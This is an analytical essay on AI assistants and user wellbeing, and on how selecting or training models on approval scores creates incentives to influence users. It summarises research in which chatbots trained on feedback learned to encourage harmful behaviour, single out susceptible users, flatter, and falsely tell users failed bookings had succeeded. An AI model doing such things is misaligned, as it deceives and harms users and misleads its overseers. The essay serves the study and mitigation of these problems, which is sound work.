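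The study's headline finding is that people who said they used AI deliberately rated their lives higher, while time spent on Claude had almost no relationship with those ratings. Differences in how people use rating scales could produce some of this pattern. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will score high on both deliberate use and wellbeing, but that habit doesn't affect the minutes in Anthropic's logs. A few calibration questions would show how much of the link between deliberate use and wellbeing remains after researchers adjust for such habits.

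The overall fall in capability is small enough for a modest reporting effect to explain it. The average score would fall by the observed 0.09 if 9 in every 100 people answered each capability question one point lower. The fall among young adults would require 27 in every 100 to do so. In their sycophancy trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference in social satisfaction of about 3% of the length of their scale. The overall fall in capability is about 2% of the length of Anthropic's scale, and the fall among young adults is almost 7%. A reporting effect as large as the difference in the trial could therefore account for the overall fall, but for only about half of the fall among young adults.

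Young adults may really have lost skills. In the interviews, 25% of those aged 18 to 24 said a skill had deteriorated since they started using AI, compared with 7% of those over 45. But the survey included no test of skill, as Exame's *Usar o Claude faz diferença no bem-estar?* (2026) points out, and people who reported losing a skill rated their capabilities no lower than others did. HuffPost Greece reports that the researchers suggest many people now count what they can do with AI as part of their own capabilities. That would be reconceptualization, and it would hide losses rather than create them. If a quarter of young adults had rated themselves one point lower for a lost skill, the group's average would have fallen by a further 0.25. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) reports that 39% of the skills people said they had improved depended on AI.

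Young adults may also have been learning more slowly without having lost anything. The largest fall was on the statement about gaining new skills and knowledge, which Anthropic's researchers interpret as a sense of slowing down. Someone who learned a great deal in the spring and less over the summer could give a lower answer in September despite being more skilled than ever. The capability score combines this statement with others that may not measure the same thing. 凤凰网 reports an internal consistency of only 0.60 to 0.69 out of 1 for the study's scales, a measure of how closely answers to related questions agree. It also gives the 0.27 figure for the statement about new skills, while the other news reports give it for capability as a whole.

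The participants may instead have raised their standards. A student who has watched Claude write a program in a minute may no longer think a month of learning to code counts for much. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the fall, and people who used it more felt, if anything, slightly more capable. This is some evidence against a simple effect of heavier use. But a few striking examples could change someone's standards, and more hours with the assistant might not change them further. Anthropic also had usage data only from personal accounts for its own products, so it would not have seen any increase in a participant's use of ChatGPT.

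Another explanation is that Claude changed between the two surveys. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's contained sycophantic replies. By September, these figures had fallen to 1% and 0.5%. If flattery had been inflating people's views of their abilities, they could have rated themselves lower as it declined, without losing any skill. The drop in ratings should then be larger among women, which Anthropic could check with the data it already has. However, the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear effect of flattery on self-assessment, which makes this explanation less likely.

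Finally, the fall may have nothing to do with AI. Many young people start a course or a job in September, and being a beginner can make people feel less capable. The age pattern fits this explanation. 凤凰网 reports that people aged 25 to 34 also gave the statement about new skills lower ratings in September, while those aged 35 to 54 gave it about the same ratings and those over 55 gave it slightly higher ones. But younger people might also be more susceptible to an assistant's influence, so the age pattern doesn't show which explanation is right.

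Three more measures, each taken in both March and September, would help separate these explanations. Participants could take a skill test without AI and rate the progress of an invented learner, and people of the same age who don't use AI could answer the same questions. The table lists what each explanation predicts if it accounts for the whole decline.

| Explanation | Users' skill test without AI | Users' rating of the invented learner | Capability ratings of non-users |
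|---|---|---|---|
| AI use caused a loss of skill | Scores fall | No change | No change |
| AI use slowed learning | Scores rise less than those of non-users | No change | No change |
| AI use raised the standard | Scores change as much as those of non-users | Falls | No change |
| Claude became less flattering | Scores change as much as those of non-users | No change | No change |
| A new course or job lowered confidence | Scores change as much as those of non-users | No change | Fall equally |

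Several explanations could be partly right, and people who avoid AI may differ from users in other ways. HuffPost Greece reports that Anthropic is preparing a study of young people that will include some who don't use Claude. The study could show whether the fall is specific to Claude users, as long as the others don't rely on a different assistant. Researchers would still need the skill test and the invented learner to distinguish a lost skill from a raised standard.

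## What happens when the results are used to choose or train the assistant

Assistant B makes its users rate any given life 0.4 points higher, but so far this side effect has brought its developer no advantage. Suppose the developer now surveys the users of several versions and releases the one that scores highest. A version with a stronger side effect is then more likely to be released. If later versions are built from the released one, the tendency to tell users that other people's lives are dull could grow with each release, although nobody intended it.

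This kind of selection can happen even if an outside institute writes the survey questions, hides them from every version of the assistant and sends the developer only one average score per version. The versions don't need a goal or any information about the survey, because the developer does the selecting by keeping some versions and discarding others. In the same way, a farmer who saves seed from the tallest plants gets taller plants.

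Companies already choose assistants this way, though usually by how much people use them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team evaluated candidate versions, released the best and compared each new release with a baseline in a seven-day randomized test on users. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The tests did not measure wellbeing, but a developer could run the same process with a wellbeing score in place of engagement.

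### Picking the best of ten versions

Suppose a developer has ten candidate versions. Their effects on wellbeing vary around the same average with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale, and so do their reporting effects. The two vary independently, both follow a bell curve, and the survey is large enough for sampling error not to matter. Each version's score is the sum of the two effects, so the scores have a standard deviation of

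*√(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141*

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winning version therefore scores, on average, about 0.22 points above the average candidate (1.54 × 0.141). Half of this advantage is a reporting effect, because a version can reach the top just as easily by making users rate their lives more generously as by improving their lives.

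In general, the share of the advantage that comes from reporting is

*(SD of reporting effects)² ÷ [(SD of effects on wellbeing)² + (SD of reporting effects)²]*

The table keeps the standard deviation of the effects on wellbeing at 0.1.

| SD of reporting effects | Winner's expected score advantage | Part that is a gain in wellbeing | Part that is a reporting effect | Reporting share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
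| 0.05 | 0.172 | 0.138 | 0.034 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 0.218 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 0.344 | 0.069 | 0.275 | 80% |

When reporting effects vary more, the winner's score goes up while the real benefit goes down. A developer who saw only the scores would think the contest in the bottom row had been the most successful. Testing more candidates does not change the share of the winner's advantage that comes from reporting effects. With 100 candidates instead of ten, the advantage in the middle row rises to about 0.35, and half of it is still a reporting effect.

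Repeating the survey with other users would correct for luck, but it would not remove the reporting effect either. With 1,000 users per version and a standard deviation of 2 points in their answers, the winner's expected advantage would be about 0.24 points, including 0.04 from sampling error. A new survey would reduce the advantage to about 0.20 points, but half of that would still be a reporting effect because the new users would have been talking to the same assistant.

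The effects of selection also accumulate over repeated rounds. If each winner became the starting point for ten new versions with the same spread, five rounds would raise the score by about 1.1 points, of which more than 0.5 would be a reporting effect. This is an upper estimate, because the spread would probably shrink as the easy changes ran out.

If an assistant's effects on wellbeing and on how users report it are independent, choosing the top scorer still does users some good on average. But the two effects can also be negatively correlated, for example if the versions that flatter users most also take up the most of their evenings. Suppose reporting effects have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of −0.6 with effects on wellbeing. The winner would then score about 0.25 above average but leave its users about 0.02 worse off than the average candidate would.

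Nobody has measured how much reporting effects vary between versions of a real assistant. A spread of 0.1 in overall life satisfaction is an assumption, but a plausible one given the difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found between assistants.

### When a system can change its evaluator

Training goes further than selection because it changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores many of a model's responses and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. If the scores come from people whom the model can influence, training gives it an influence incentive, meaning that it can score higher by changing the people who evaluate it.

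Carroll and colleagues describe this with a model in which the evaluator's state of mind is one of the things the system can affect. They write θ for everything that shapes a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the person scores each action *a* by the outlook they have at that moment, then over *n* steps

*total score = R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θₙ, aₙ)*

A system can increase this total by doing things the person already likes, or by changing θ so that the person likes what it does. By their definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every best strategy for it makes the person's standards develop differently than if the system had done nothing.

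Their example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and rates the first act of influence at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, then influencing him at every one of *n* steps earns

*−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)*

Converting Bob and keeping him converted gives a total score of −100 over one step, 0 over two, +100 over three and +800 over ten. Leaving him alone is equally good over two steps, but over any longer period the system's best strategy is to convert him and keep influencing him, because he would return to his original outlook if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible outlooks and cannot return to the first after leaving it. If the system can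 earn a higher average score from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, influence becomes the best strategy once the period is long enough.

Measuring results over a shorter period is not reliably safer. A recommender system scored only on the next click does best by showing clickbait, and users' loss of trust shows up in the score only over a longer period. A developer therefore cannot remove incentives to influence people just by surveying them after a week instead of a year.

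Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose and find that each either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

| Objective | How it scores the system | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment by the person's standards at that moment | Pays for influence that raises later scores |
| Final reward | The whole period by the person's standards at the end | Ignores any earlier objections |
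| Initial reward | The whole period by the person's standards at the start | Locks in early standards, even if the person later suffers for it |
| Natural shifts reward | By the standards the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people beyond that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current standards, while forbidding any change in how they develop | May leave little to do except nothing |
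| Myopic reward | Only the next step | Still allows clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | By one set of standards that the designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and the system may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Allows only behaviour that is at least as good as having no system, by every standard the person could come to hold | Often allows only doing nothing |

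A wellbeing survey after six months of use is closest to the final reward, because respondents judge by the standards they have at the end. This objective favours influence even more than the one in the calculation above. Once converted, Bob looks back and approves of the first act too, so converting him is worthwhile after a single step.

These small invented cases show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The model also assumes that the system finds the best possible strategy. A developer choosing among ten versions may find that none of them does anything like converting Bob. The incentive indicates which behavior selection favors, but how strongly selection favors it depends on how many versions the developer tries and how much they differ.

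### What optimizing for approval has produced

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on influence incentives in chatbots. The researchers started with a small Meta model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on the rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process. Some simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and approved when the chatbot supported them. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage them. Other users asked for help with a booking that failed because of a technical error, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

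When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from clues in the conversation and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Such harm would barely change an average over all users, and might not show up at all if those 2% had come to approve of how they were treated. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to distinguish the trained models from the original. When the researchers had one of these models write out its reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

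The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. It is good evidence that training can exploit such feedback, but it does not show how many real users would give it. Thumbs-up ratings also provide much more information than a survey. They arrive immediately and apply to one reply to one person, whereas a developer who uses a survey to choose among ten versions receives ten averages. Selection by survey should therefore produce influence that is cruder and less tailored to individuals.

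Reactions from real users have produced milder distortions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained partly to attract "love" reactions. Messages that ended with an affectionate goodbye had often received these reactions, so the models began to say goodbye more. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of the original model's responses, in 2.0% after moderate training for reactions, and in 2.8% after more aggressive training, which sometimes led the model to repeat the word over and over. The goodbyes raised the model's score for reasons that had little to do with quality, but nothing suggests that they changed what users thought of their lives.

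Human preferences do not always favour flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this gap came from cases where agreeing was appropriate. The collections differed more on mistaken claims about morals or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the response they prefer, the gap was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3, meaning people slightly preferred the less agreeable response. How much training on approval rewards flattery therefore depends on whom the developer asks and how.

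Using an AI judge instead of people does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random moved the results in both directions. Across 14 existing models, placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. This effect requires no selection, but a developer who found that personalized versions scored better would have a reason to keep the personalization.

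*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what kind of assistant selecting for satisfaction scores would produce. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of the model GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right one 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

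Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points less respectful than the baseline, 0.64 less satisfying and 0.52 less trustworthy. They became less confident in their opinions in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% of discussions with the baseline. In a separate study, 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails did not differ detectably in quality between versions.

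A developer choosing by satisfaction would have released the baseline and given up 22 percentage points of accuracy under pressure. But they would have had no reason to choose either sycophantic version, since neither was rated significantly higher than the baseline. Approval may rise with agreement up to a point and then level off, perhaps because the baseline was already very agreeable.

Naveed and Fain did not train or select any models, and they measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks. People may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its independence. If so, a warmer version could keep most of the accuracy and lose less approval. Satisfaction with a conversation is also different from life satisfaction.

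### Scoring by the user's earlier standards

A developer could avoid rewarding changed standards by scoring every version by the standards users held before they began using the assistant. In the notation of the control-group comparison, this score is r₀(H₁). Nobody in a trial gives that rating, so the developer would have to predict it, for example from a model of how each user judged lives before first use. Selecting versions on the predicted ratings would then reward prediction errors that raise the score, just as selection rewarded reporting effects.

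Judging people's outcomes by their earlier standards would rightly count against the assistant that talked the young man out of nursing. But it might also count against the one that helped the abused woman, if she once believed a good wife puts up with such treatment. Carroll and colleagues call this problem lock-in. Updating the standards every year does not necessarily solve it, because people whom the assistant has already influenced may confirm their new standards.

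This kind of scoring also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will leave people's standards alone. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate it if he became one. A system that scores itself by his original ambition would push him into poetry, which would change his standards, and then keep him there because his earlier self would have approved.

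### Ignoring effects that pass through opinions

Another approach leaves people's standards out of the objective. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) represents a system's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. On a social media feed, the choice of posts affects the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks. If the system is rewarded for clicks, a path of arrows runs from its choice of posts through the user's opinions to its reward, so it may have an incentive to control those opinions. It has no such incentive if there is no such path.

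The designer cannot stop posts from affecting opinions but can change the reward. Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing the user's mind is not rewarded. The predictions must exclude the effects of changed opinions, so they suggest training the model on people who have each seen only one post. The equivalent for an assistant would be to learn only from first conversations, which contain little information about whether someone will be better off after eight months. The incentive to influence users can also return through a proxy. If users who feel dependent on the assistant also sleep more regularly, a reward for regular sleep could encourage dependence.

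*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the idea to systems that act repeatedly. It calls a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it deliberately. The system receives credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. In the paper's example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. Going the long way earns a reward of 1, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10. The new objective calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot will use the short path.

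One drawback is that the robot earns 1 instead of 10. An assistant that gave up influence over opinions would similarly lose to competitors on any ordinary satisfaction score. The designer also needs to estimate how opinions would have developed without the system. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted alternative, assuming a natural trend, or freezing opinions at their starting point. Experiments alone cannot identify the quantity the system is supposed to maximize, except for effects that take a single step. Even a large randomized trial of an assistant would need further assumptions to identify it.

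Farquhar and colleagues ran a simulation that resembles a developer choosing among versions. A population of recommender systems served simulated users, and at regular intervals copies of the best-scoring systems replaced the worst. When the scores were calculated as if users' preferences had not responded to the systems, preferences drifted less and recommendations remained about as accurate. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The method removes the reward for influencing users, but systems can still influence them as a side effect, so it is safe only if people's opinions are robust to such effects. The woman with the evening conversations could have raised her expectations of her husband in the same way if her assistant had been trained like this.

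The method also leaves out benefits. The abused woman is safer because she changed her mind about her marriage, but an objective that ignored any effect the assistant had by changing her opinions would not count that benefit. It would also exclude much of the good done by teaching and therapy, which work largely by changing how people think.

### Using the survey only to veto releases

A developer could choose versions on other grounds, such as accuracy or cost, and use the wellbeing survey only to block those that score too low. This weakens the selection for versions that inflate users' ratings but does not end it, because among versions that do users equal good, those that lead users to rate their wellbeing more generously are less likely to be blocked.

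Suppose the developer blocks any of the ten versions that scores below the average expected of such candidates, then chooses among the rest for reasons unrelated to wellbeing. The released version's expected score is then about 0.11 above that average, and half of that difference, 0.056, is a reporting effect. The reporting effect would be 0.109 if the developer picked the top scorer, and about 0.014 if it blocked only versions scoring in the lowest tenth of the expected range.

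A lenient veto lets through more versions that lower wellbeing. A version that lowers it by 0.1 points relative to the average candidate would pass the strict veto only 16% of the time, but the lenient one 79% of the time. However, the strict veto would also block 16% of the versions that raise wellbeing by 0.1 points, because those versions make users judge their lives more severely. An assistant that tells people uncomfortable truths could easily be one of them.

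These figures assume that the developer abandons a blocked version. A developer who keeps adjusting it until it passes is optimizing for the score again. Williams and colleagues found a similar problem when they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The filter reduced harm in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder to detect.

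### Limiting kinds of influence directly

Instead of adjusting the score, a developer can prohibit specific behaviour, such as stating as fact what a user's partner is thinking or inventing comparisons with other people's lives. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues for relying on prohibitions in general, on the grounds that people who compare two responses cannot fully separate the better one from the more agreeable one, and that collecting more comparisons doesn't help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a tiny gap in Community Alignment, which suggests that this view is too pessimistic and that better-designed comparisons can remove much of the bias.

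Developers can also look for unwanted influence in what users do later. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours at different delays instead of one immediate reaction. A developer could then see which behaviour a model was exploiting and penalize it. This works only for behaviour that the developer records and can interpret, so it may miss a subtle change in what someone expects of a marriage.

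Whoever writes a prohibition has to name the influence in advance, which means deciding which influence is acceptable. A ban on commenting on users' partners would have protected the woman with the evening conversations from falsely believing that her husband despised her, but it would also have kept the assistant from helping the abused woman. Limits can also reduce users' approval. In tests by Naveed and Fain, the objective version accepted the user's framing of a situation in about 20% of responses, compared with 50% for the baseline, but people found it the least satisfying version.

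An incomplete set of limits can still improve selection based on the survey. If the limits halved the spread of reporting effects among the ten versions, from 0.10 to 0.05, the reporting effect in the winner's score would fall from 0.109 to 0.034. The expected gain in wellbeing would rise from 0.109 to 0.138, because a version would be less likely to win by changing how its users answer.
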